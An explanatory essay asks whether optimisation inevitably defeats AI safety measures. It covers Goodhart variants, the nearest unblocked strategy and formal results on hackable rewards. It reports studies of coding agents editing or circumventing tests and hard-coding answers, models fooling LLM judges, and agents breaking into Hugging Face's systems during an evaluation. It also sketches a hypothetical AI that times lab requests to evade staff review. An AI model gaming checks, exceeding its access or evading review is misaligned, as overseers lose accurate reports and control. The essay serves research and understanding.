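# Is exploitation fundamental? Whether optimisation defeats safety measures, and the case for hard technical constraints over social ones

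## What does the exploitation hypothesis claim?

The exploitation hypothesis claims that a powerful AI system optimising for a high score will eventually get around any rule, penalty or supervisor, and that safety therefore requires hard technical constraints, which remove the harmful option altogether. The idea has no single founding text. It draws on economics, computer security, and many experiments in which AI systems earned high scores without doing the intended task.

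If the hypothesis is right, effort that now goes into company policies, AI laws and better training would do more good if it went into secure hardware and verified software. Some critics regard gaming as a training defect that better training can fix. Others think safety must depend mostly on institutions, because no technical constraint can cover everything people care about.

"Exploitation" here means using a flaw to get a result that the designers wanted to prevent, as in computer security. It does not mean taking unfair advantage of workers, as it does in economics. It is also unrelated to the explore/exploit trade-off in machine learning, which is about how long a learner should keep trying unfamiliar actions before it settles on the best one it knows.

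### Optimisation, proxies and gaming

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours whatever scores highest. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI models, applies it by letting a model attempt a task many times and adjusting it toward the attempts that earned the most reward. A planning program applies it by comparing thousands of possible moves and picking the top one. So does a company that tries twenty versions of a web page and keeps the one with the most clicks.

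The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody really wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, describes NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Wins are so rare that an AI agent learns nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly rewarded the in-game score instead. At a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters there. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Dharna and colleagues explain that designers still need proxies because some goals, like winning NetHack, are achieved too rarely to learn from, and others, like a suitably polite tone, are too hard to state exactly.

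Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task or rule while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the reward or score used to train or grade an AI system. Some researchers use the terms more loosely. Dharna and colleagues treat them as synonyms, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which introduces tests for such behaviour, defines reward hacking broadly as shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements while violating its intended objective. The narrower definition distinguishes what the NetHack agents did from the use of a tax loophole, which is specification gaming but involves no AI or reward signal.

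Dharna and colleagues distinguish two common sources of reward hacking because they need different fixes. Sometimes the reward itself is flawed, as in NetHack, and the designer has to change what earns points. In other cases the scoring is reasonable but the environment is too permissive, and the agent finds a glitch or an omission that lets it skip the challenge. The designer then has to fix the bug or enforce a limit that everyone had taken for granted.

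### A coding agent that can edit its own tests

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Suppose a programmer asks one for a function and supplies tests, which are short programs that run the function and compare its output with the right answer. The job counts as done when the tests pass, which is a proxy for the working software the programmer wants. But the agent can edit the tests, so it can finish either by writing a function that works or by changing the tests.

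Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this situation experimentally in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered tests so that they contradicted the written task, for instance by requiring a prime-number checker to report that 7 is not prime, and told the agents to follow the written task. No honest solution could then pass, so every pass was a cheat. The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, against explicit instructions. The other three methods left the test file unchanged. Agents wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often the test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly.

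Newer models still engage in reward hacking. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight leading models programming problems whose tests were faulty by accident, and in 23.6 per cent of runs the agents tampered with the tests or hard-coded answers. That figure overstates the rate for models in general, because Gomez had first dropped six models that fell short of an 8 per cent cheating rate. The study defines reward hacking by the agent's actions alone, so editing a test file counts whatever the agent's reason and even if its solution is correct. This definition avoids arguments about what an AI system "intends", but it also counts an agent that repairs a broken test in good faith.

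Exploitation can have worse consequences than a spoiled test. Gomez also describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents faced tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for workarounds, and eventually broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform.

### Three kinds of safety measure

A safety measure is anything that people put in place to keep a system's behaviour within bounds. The usual way of dividing such measures owes a lot to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In an article on how governments might regulate the internet, Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, named four things that regulate behaviour:

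- Law threatens punishment by the state, as a speed limit does.
- Norms threaten punishment by a community. Talk politics in a newsgroup about knitting and its members will turn on you.
- Markets regulate by price.
- Architecture is the physical world as people find it or have built it. Nobody can snoop through a solid wall. Online, software plays this part, for example by demanding a password.

Lessig adds in a footnote that the four constraints work at different times. Law and norms punish people afterwards, though people who have absorbed a norm also hold themselves back beforehand. Markets and architecture constrain people as they act: "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on."

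A hard technical constraint is architecture in this sense. It removes an option, so it works whether or not the system cooperates. A social measure leaves the option open but gives reasons against taking it. Social measures include laws, norms, instructions, penalties, contracts and oversight bodies. Markets are harder to classify because a price takes effect immediately, as a wall does, but they count as social because anyone with enough money can still take the option.

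Arguments about "hard or social" measures tend to leave out trained dispositions, which are tendencies that training gives a system. They change what the system tries to do but not what it can do. The nearest equivalent in Lessig's scheme is a norm that a person has absorbed. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* offers a closer match. It appears on Arbital, a website on AI alignment to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed much of the material, and it distinguishes three ways to get good behaviour from an advanced AI, with internet access as the example. A well-directed AI uses the connection for good ends because its own goals favour them. A limited AI does not use the connection because its programmers have not yet approved that domain. Opposition means cutting the cable and putting the machine in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case it tries to get out. Direction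 and limitation both affect what the system attempts, while opposition affects what it can achieve.

For the coding agent, the hard constraint is a file permission that lets it read the tests but not change them. The social measure is an instruction not to edit them, or a warning that a reviewer will reject any work that changes the test folder. An agent with the right trained disposition does not try to edit the tests, even though it could. A penalty is a social measure if the agent foresees and weighs it, but applying the same penalty thousands of times in training is a way to produce a disposition.

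Law can also work through architecture. Lessig's example is smoking. A government can ban it, tax it or campaign against it, but it can also make manufacturers take nicotine out of cigarettes. A legislature could likewise require AI companies to install hard constraints, so supporters of the exploitation hypothesis can still think law is useful. They claim that when a system tries something harmful, a hard technical constraint has to stop it, rather than a social one.

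### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for the hypothesis runs as follows.

1. Every safety measure is incomplete: it misses some of the cases that its designers cared about.
2. A strong enough search reaches the gaps.
3. The search finds gaps faster than people close them.
4. Social measures work only through detection or goodwill, and a strong optimiser can game both.
5. Hard technical constraints depend on neither detection nor goodwill, so they hold.

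Therefore safety should rest on hard technical constraints.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, supports the claim of incompleteness in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Schneier observes that people never list every exception to a wish, and that among humans shared context fills in the rest. Economists make a similar point about contracts, which cannot provide for every contingency. But Schneier's argument is about goals, and premise 1 is about safety measures. A goal such as "maximise profit" applies to everything a system might do, while a measure such as making a file read-only covers one thing and may cover it completely. The premise is therefore much easier to defend for broad goals and prohibitions than for narrow blocks.

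Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of premise 2. The essay *AI safety mindset* compares building a bridge with securing a computer. The bridge engineer needs one design that stands up. The security engineer needs a design against which every attack fails, or in logical notation:

- Bridge: ∃d such that d works.
- Security: ∃d such that ∀a, attack a fails against d.

The added "for all" makes success harder to reach and to recognise, since a design that has survived every attack so far may fail against the next. The comparison applies even to an AI system that isn't hostile, as long as it searches widely for ways to score higher. If designers forbid one exploit, the search may settle on the most similar option that the ban does not cover, known as the "nearest unblocked strategy".

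Experimental support comes from the research group FAR.AI, whose essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes present-day AI systems as "exploitable by default". The researchers had trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games. They chose Go because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. The result is evidence against the hope that weaknesses disappear once a system becomes good enough at its task, though the opponent was built specifically to exploit KataGo. The researchers also accept that weaknesses do disappear in a small enough domain; a perfect player of tic-tac-toe, for example, cannot be exploited.

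The supporters first disagree about speed. Schneier accepts premise 3 for the present, arguing in the talk *The Coming AI Hackers* that any system of rules, from tax codes to financial markets, can be hacked, and that society patches those systems at human speed. A tax authority that copes with a few new loopholes a year could not cope with thousands. Harvard Magazine (2023) also reported Schneier's point that a software company can send out a repair quickly, while laws and institutions change much more slowly. Yet Schneier expects defenders to gain in the long run, because they can use the same AI tools to find loopholes in a law or a program before it takes effect. In the meantime, Schneier's remedy is governance that can respond quickly, which is a social measure.

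Researchers at FAR.AI worry that when one AI model grades another during training, the model being trained may find the grader's mistakes faster than humans can correct them. Still, they put the chance that nobody ever makes AI systems robust against such attacks at only 35 per cent. They gave 20 per cent to a solution before "transformative" AI arrives and 45 per cent to one afterwards. These are subjective guesses, but they show that people who take exploitation very seriously still think a solution is more likely than not. They prefer alignment methods that work even when some of the AI components are vulnerable.

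Lessig's article illustrates premise 4, although it is not about AI. A shopkeeper can obey a law against selling pornography to children because a child looks like a child. Website operators in 1999 could not tell which visitors were children, so the same law was far less effective online. Detection can also fail because someone works to defeat it. Schneier cites Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it, and got away with it for years. On goodwill, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that agents sometimes break instructions against cheating even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning.

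Trained dispositions are a problem for this step. If training can produce a system that reliably does not look for loopholes, then its goodwill is real and social measures can rely on it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky treats opposition strictly as a fallback, to be added after direction and limitation, because nobody should run a search for ways to do harm and then rely on it finding none. One of the main sources of premise 2 therefore counts against the conclusion.

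The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro come closest to accepting the whole argument. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that malicious AIs will very likely find and exploit any vulnerability that a mathematical proof has not ruled out. They propose hardware that cannot run software without a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. Compliance would not depend on fear of legal punishment, because software without such a proof could not run. Society would still choose the standards that the hardware enforces.

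Other writers doubt that such proofs are possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real general AI would never stray far from its original goal. This doubt is a stronger objection to promises about everything an AI does, such as that it will never lie, than to a proof that a particular lock will stay shut.

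Premise 1 poses a more awkward problem for premise 5, because if every safety measure is incomplete, hard constraints are incomplete too. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests stopped coding agents from editing the tests, but the agents could still recognise a test's input or redefine "equals". The programmer could therefore end up with software that did not work even though the constraint held. The specification gap is the difference between what a constraint formally requires and what its designers wanted. A defender of the hypothesis has to show that this gap is smaller, or at least easier to close, for hard constraints than for the alternatives.

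### A weak version and a strong one

On the weak version of the hypothesis, gaming is always a risk. Anyone who designs a safety measure should expect optimisation to push systems towards its gaps, and the measure's success with today's systems is limited evidence that it will work on stronger ones. This version needs only modest forms of premises 1 and 2, and people who test AI already work on much the same assumption. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that the scoring of AI evaluations must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the models being tested.

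The strong version is that gaming eventually defeats everything except a hard constraint. It requires all five premises, and premise 3 has to stay true indefinitely, which neither Schneier nor FAR.AI's researchers believe it will. Examples of cheating, however many, establish only the weak version. A good record can't refute the strong version, because "eventually" sets no deadline and a defender can always reply that the optimiser was not yet strong enough.

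Trends are more informative. FAR.AI researchers suggest comparing how fast resistance to attack and general abilities improve as AI systems grow. If resistance improves more slowly, the gap between them widens with every generation of models, as we would expect if the strong version were true. If it improves faster, the gap should eventually close. In 2023, the researchers knew of no quantitative laws describing how robustness changes as systems grow.

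## How does optimisation find the gaps in a safety measure?

A safety measure has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and it nearly always uses a proxy to do so. A content filter compares an answer with known dangerous ones. A reviewer looks for signs of trouble in a program and rarely has time to trace everything it could do. The gaps are the cases where the proxy misclassifies the behaviour.

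### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy breaks its link with the goal. The mildest is regressional. Suppose a company trains many versions of a chatbot, gives each a safety test and releases the top scorer. Each score is the version's true safety plus some luck:

score = true safety + noise

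If the two terms are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a version that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points safer than average, and the other 5 points are luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. A company that trusted the first score would therefore overestimate how safe the top scorer is. But as Garrabrant pointed out in an earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the top scorer is still the best choice, and a second test with independent errors gives a fair estimate of how good it really is.

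Extremal failures come from unusual cases. A filter may work well on the kinds of answer its designers collected, but a search through a million candidates will turn up some that resemble none of them, and the filter's scores for those may be meaningless. Garrabrant's example is height, which helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant add the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which is when a warning matters most. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, notes that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

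Causal failures start with the overseers' own intervention. Suppose the company notices that its more careful coding agents explain their changes at length, so it requires a long explanation before it approves any change. This requirement does not make the agents more careful, because the long explanations were a result of care, not a cause of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same problem in reward models, which are AI models that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score answers higher just for being long. Optimising a chatbot against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

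In the adversarial variant, somebody with different goals knows the measure and games it. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the modern example of the energy company Enron, which legally manipulated electricity prices by planning maintenance around a pricing system whose criteria it knew. The equivalent for AI safety would be a system that behaves well while it is too weak to gain from misbehaving, and so passes every test. Gao and colleagues expected no such effects in their experiments because they thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned against extrapolating to stronger models. By September 2026, MIRI was reporting that more capable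 models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that the regressional variant seems remote from what the original law was about. Separating the categories is still useful because their remedies differ. A second test corrects for luck, stopping short of the highest possible score avoids the strangest cases, and checking what causes what avoids the problem with the long explanations. Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that regressional and extremal failures are mistakes of over-optimisation, which people ought to be able to avoid. Against adversaries, Garrabrant suggests little beyond keeping the measure secret, and doubts that this would work against a superintelligent one. The case for hard constraints therefore looks strongest where the system itself is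 working against the measure.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose an AI agent handles a shop's complaints and is scored on how many it closes in a day. It has five options. The last column shows what each is worth to the customers, on an arbitrary scale.

| Action | Score | Score after first penalty | Score after second penalty | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete complaints unread | 100 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
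| Mark complaints as duplicates, unread | 95 | 95 | −5 | −75 |
| Send a stock apology and close | 80 | 80 | 80 | −40 |
| Solve the problem, then close | 40 | 40 | 40 | +60 |
| Pass the complaint to a human | 10 | 10 | 10 | +30 |

At first the agent deletes every complaint. The programmers subtract 100 points for deletion, so the agent starts marking complaints as duplicates, which is almost as bad for the customers. When the programmers penalise that too, the agent switches to stock apologies. The replacements resemble each other because deletion scored well by avoiding the work of reading complaints, and any other action that avoids this work also scores well.

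Removing the delete button would have had the same result as the first penalty. The agent would still have had other ways to cheat, as the coding agents with read-only tests did.

A third penalty would fix the problem in the table, because only honest options would remain. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that real systems do not run out of options so easily. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it behaves well until it becomes clever enough to think of giving them heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, so it plans to invent a new one. Later it thinks of building a separate machine to administer the drug, then of paying humans to do it, then of running an advertising campaign. After the last patch it goes back to helping landladies with the rubbish, and the problem seems to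 be fixed. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

The article gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. The system must search for whatever leads to its goal. The range of options must be too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer can check every square. Finally, the designers must be unable to state exactly what counts as a good result. Chess meets the second condition but not the third, because a program can recognise checkmate, so chess programs don't need an endless series of patches.

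If the conditions do hold, programmers can learn very little from a quiet period after a patch, since the next substitute may appear only when the system becomes more capable. Arbital therefore recommends whitelisting, or permitting only actions that people have explicitly approved. The shop could let its agent read complaints and draft replies, but let only a human close complaints. The choice between listing forbidden actions and listing allowed ones may matter as much as the choice between technical and social limits.

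Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that maximising an explicit goal with added penalties looks "totally doomed", and that sensible developers would therefore build something else. The article predicts that advanced systems will end up maximising something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers call them. Stuart Armstrong's *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explores a middle course, in which the AI learns from the patches instead of treating each as another obstacle. Arbital's answer to such proposals is that human-made examples are unlikely to cover everything people care about.

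### Why no intent is needed

An AI system can find loopholes without looking for them, because reinforcement learning acts on whatever the model happens to produce. If one attempt in a hundred contains an oddity that the grader rewards, training makes the oddity slightly more common in the next batch, where it earns more reward.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this process. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second AI model as the only judge of its answers. Such judges have strange flaws. Some accept a lone "{" as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The researchers predicted which flaw the model would exploit first by calculating each one's "exposure", the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

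exposure = answers per step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Each step had 256 answers, so a pattern that appears in 4 per cent of them and gets past the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3 per cent of answers earns less than one, even if it gets past the judge 90 per cent of the time. The common pattern therefore gets more reinforcement, although the rare one reveals a worse flaw in the judge.

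Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main training runs. It began with the pattern that had the highest exposure in all 12, but with the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. When the researchers blocked a winning pattern, exploitation began 10 or 20 steps later with a different one. These findings can be described without referring to the model's goals.

The experiment also shows that blind selection can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 patterns. The researchers had to plant these patterns through earlier fine-tuning, and the comparison runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

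In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded a four-billion-parameter model for solving programming problems, but left it able to overwrite the function that tested its solutions. Nobody prompted it or explicitly trained it to cheat, but in every run it learned to do so within about 100 training steps, and afterwards it cheated 79 per cent of the time.

Selection can work without changing a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) extends the idea to choosing the best of many candidates and to automatic searches for better prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt search in which an LLM judge gave high marks to explanations that contained certain keywords. The search settled on a prompt that opened every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning or breaking any rule. Developers can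 weaken such searches by capping the number of candidates or penalising large changes in behaviour, though *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* observes that a hard constraint sometimes removes an exploit more directly.

The same process can expose gaps in laws. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, reconstructed 32 real sets of rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, including the US rule on share trading by company insiders. They trained a language model by rewarding plans that achieved good results under these rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes. Sampling many plans from the same model without training found 54 per cent, so repeated sampling accounts for most of the result. The model may have read about some of these loopholes beforehand,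 so the result is better evidence that selection brings out known tricks than that it produces new ones.

### What planning adds

Selection usually has to reward the use of a loophole many times before that behaviour becomes established. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before this happened. A system that can plan might work out a loophole from its knowledge of the situation and use it on the first attempt.

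The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that even this requires no hidden motive. In its story, a developer builds a text model with no wants, no memory and no long-term plans. The developer asks it how to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, it writes a short program that requests a list of ideas from the model, gets the model to write code for each idea, and runs the code. The model writes this because a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question, not because it wants paperclips.

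In the essay, the program then grows into a self-improving network that kills everyone. That takes many further steps, any of which could fail, and the last is less convincing than the first. In what the essay presents as the true ending, the developer reads the program and decides not to run it. A coding agent runs the code it writes, so this check disappears unless somebody builds it in.

Planning might also find a way around a trained disposition. For example, an AI might design biology experiments and send the instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that leads towards deceiving people. Long instructions come back late because staff review them. The AI cannot think about avoiding the review, but it can study the delays as a statistical pattern. It restates the problem as a puzzle about routes through a network, in which the staff are points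 and their checking habits determine the delay on each route. It then solves the puzzle with methods it normally uses for strategy games. The solution is to send a dozen small requests first and hold the long one for a particular weekday. The instructions escape close review without the AI ever having a thought that its training would have stopped.

The details are fanciful, but the argument assumes only that avoiding review would help the AI finish its work, and that a good problem-solver discovers useful facts by routes nobody anticipated. Developers cannot train away general skills, such as restating a problem in simpler terms, without making the system much less useful. They could try to ensure that evading review never helps the system, or learn to read its reasoning well enough to catch the evasion. How worrying the story is depends on what training produces. A system that has learned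 only to avoid certain thoughts could behave as described, while one that cares about honesty in general might recognise the puzzle's solution as a trick and reject it.

### When one model grades another

Developers often cannot check all of an AI system's work themselves, so they use a second model to help. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the FAR.AI essay, calls these the main system and the helper. It rates five approaches to alignment by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The ratings are the researchers' subjective judgements from 2023.

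| Approach | Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Scores the main system during training | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Helps people judge work they cannot check alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Minor, since the main system copies examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
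| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | Consults copies of itself to produce better answers, from which the main system learns | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Inspect the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Ability depends on the main system's computing power and on what it knows about the helper. It may have only a general idea of how the helper works, or it may be able to query the helper or even read its code. Incentive depends mostly on whether the helper's verdict feeds into training. If it does, exploiting the helper is one way to earn reward. The exploiter may be what the essay calls "a relatively stupid optimization process", such as the training algorithm itself.

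Imitation is safer because copying examples gives a system little reason to deceive anyone, but it cannot take the system far beyond human performance. Amplification is meant to overcome that limit by having a model consult copies of itself. The model has information about its own weak points, which explains the high rating for ability, but it does better when it avoids questions that would confuse the copies. With an auditing tool, the main system is not trained against the audit. Developers still apply some optimisation pressure if they use the audit to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings, because they then keep the versions that pass.

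*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested the riskiest arrangement on school maths problems, training one model with 1.5 billion parameters against a judge twice its size. On separate problems, the judge accepted 69 per cent of the model's answers before training and 90 per cent afterwards, but the share that was actually correct fell from 61 to 59 per cent. The same recipe raised accuracy by about five percentage points when it rewarded correct answers instead. The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions containing a slip. For example, the strongest judge accepted one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

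Most of the judges were larger than the models they graded, so the arrangement can fail even when the judge is not the weaker party. Better judges held up better. Late in training, the strongest accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the others accepted between 76 and 99 per cent. The effect of the judge's lead over the model was less clear. In both comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner, but twelve combinations of small models are too few to settle the matter. Wang also cites experiments by Kenton and colleagues in which weakening a judge that was already weaker than the model sped up the hacking.

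### The unbeatability hypothesis

In a common argument about AI safety, one person proposes a goal for an AI, another finds a catastrophic loophole, the first adds a constraint, the second finds another loophole, and eventually they give up. *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous writer, argues that giving up assumes the "unbeatability hypothesis", which holds that the chance of a successful AI takeover never falls below some high level, however many constraints people add. If each constraint instead lowers the chance, say from 99 per cent to 90 and then to 80, the exchange looks more like debugging. In the complaints table, the second penalty likewise cut the harm by almost half, and a third would have ended it.

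titotal's case against the hypothesis starts from the fact that every AI has limits. Let X be the level of ability that an AI needs to take over the world without constraints, and Y the higher level it needs with them. Constraints can push Y very far above X, as a trained runner might finish a marathon but would not finish one in two hours with broken legs. Since less capable systems are easier to build, early versions of general AI will probably fall short of Y. And a takeover does not have to be impossible, only less attractive than the alternatives. An AI that wants exactly one paperclip, and has a paperclip factory, gains nothing by conquering anyone.

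The post proposes capping the goal, setting a time limit, and withholding all reward if the AI's actions have killed anyone. Each constraint has loopholes on its own. An AI with a time limit might release machines that carry on after the deadline, but those machines would eventually kill someone, which would break the condition on deaths. One commenter replied that constraints invented by the same people tend to share the same weaknesses.

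This argument is strongest for early systems, whereas Arbital's is about systems that keep improving, so both could be right. A set of constraints may hold for years and then fail once a system's ability passes a certain level. titotal replies that some tasks are beyond even a superintelligence, but concedes that an AI might tamper with the clock that measures its time limit. A supporter of hard constraints would point to this concession, because a deadline written into a goal depends on the AI's clock being right. A separate timer that cuts the power would work even if that clock were wrong, as long as the AI could not reach the timer.

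A commenter called Mauricio objected that constraints tight enough to block the known harms may also block the work people want done. An AI that considers only the next minute will be poor at long-term planning, and one that pursues only small goals cannot solve a problem that nobody knows how to divide into small parts. titotal answered that every application has some constraints that barely limit its usefulness. For example, nobody needs more than a trillion paperclips, so a cap at that number loses nothing and removes most of what an AI could gain from seizing the world's resources. Mauricio remained doubtful about systems whose whole purpose is large-scale planning. The shop faces a small version of this problem. If a human must close every complaint, the agent can no longer game the count, but somebody has to read the complaints, which is the work the shop bought the agent to avoid.

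## Is gaming mathematically inevitable?

Researchers have proved that almost any imperfect proxy ranks some worse behaviour above some better behaviour, but nobody has proved that an optimiser must find the worse behaviour or that the result must be catastrophic. The theorems that do predict harm depend on further assumptions, mostly about what the proxy leaves out and how large its errors can get, and it is often hard to tell whether a real system meets them.

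### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares policies. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a complete rule for what a system does in every situation, and its value is the total reward it can expect to earn. Two rewards are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

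J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the values under the first and second reward. If one reward is the true goal and the other is a proxy, a system could raise its proxy score while doing worse at the true goal. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are unhackable, and a higher proxy score never means a worse result.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen, is unhackable because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic (worth 1 to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2).

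The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and leave every other room alone. On average, this policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

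Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. If policies may act at random, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable with respect to each other only if they are equivalent. An unhackable proxy must therefore either reproduce the true ranking of every policy or give every policy the same score, which would make it useless. The theorem holds for any environment with a finite number of situations and actions, provided the reward depends only on the current situation and action.

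The proof is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over every situation and action, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation multiplied by the reward for doing so. Each reward is therefore like an arrow in the space of these frequencies, pointing towards policies that score higher. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. When policies can vary continuously, that step leads to a policy that scores higher under one reward and lower under the other. This remains true among policies that score close to the maximum, because there is still room among them for a small step in any direction.

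The result changes if the system has only a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random. For any true reward, there is then a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. A designer can find one by slowly rotating the true reward's arrow until two policies tie, as they must before they swap places, and using the reward at that point as the proxy. A later paper found that the proof also needs the policies' frequencies not to lie on a single line, which excludes only an unusual case. Such a proxy may not simplify the true reward much, and building one requires knowing most of the true ranking. In one example with four policies, a designer could treat two of them as equal, but treating a third as equal to them made the reward trivial.

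The finite case somewhat supports hard constraints, since removing options can make a hackable pair unhackable. But most real constraints still leave a continuous range of options, and the first theorem applies to that range. For example, a coding agent that cannot edit its tests can still vary how often it writes each possible program.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts every misranked pair of policies, including pairs that no training process would reach. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing up would score badly on dishes and very well on what people value. That possibility makes the two rewards hackable, but it is no cause for concern.

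### Planning with a flawed model

Some AI systems plan with a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to these predictions. A world model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to their true ranking. If policies can vary continuously, every non-trivial world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward do not guarantee an unexploitable world model.

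The same paper then asks how far ahead a system can plan if its designers are willing to ignore small disagreements. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities after any one action, and ε the size of disagreement that designers will tolerate, measured in units of the most reward a single step can give. Planning is safe up to a horizon of

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps. With ε = 1 and predictions that are off by at most 1 per cent, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to a hundredth of that raises H only to 101. Beyond the horizon a serious misranking becomes possible in the worst case, though a particular system may have none. So a strict yes-or-no definition makes exploitation look unavoidable, while a definition with a tolerance turns it into a question of how accurate the model is and how far ahead it plans.

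### Proxies that leave things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an AI whose proxy counts only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In their model, people want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. They proved that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it further, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts, and score higher.

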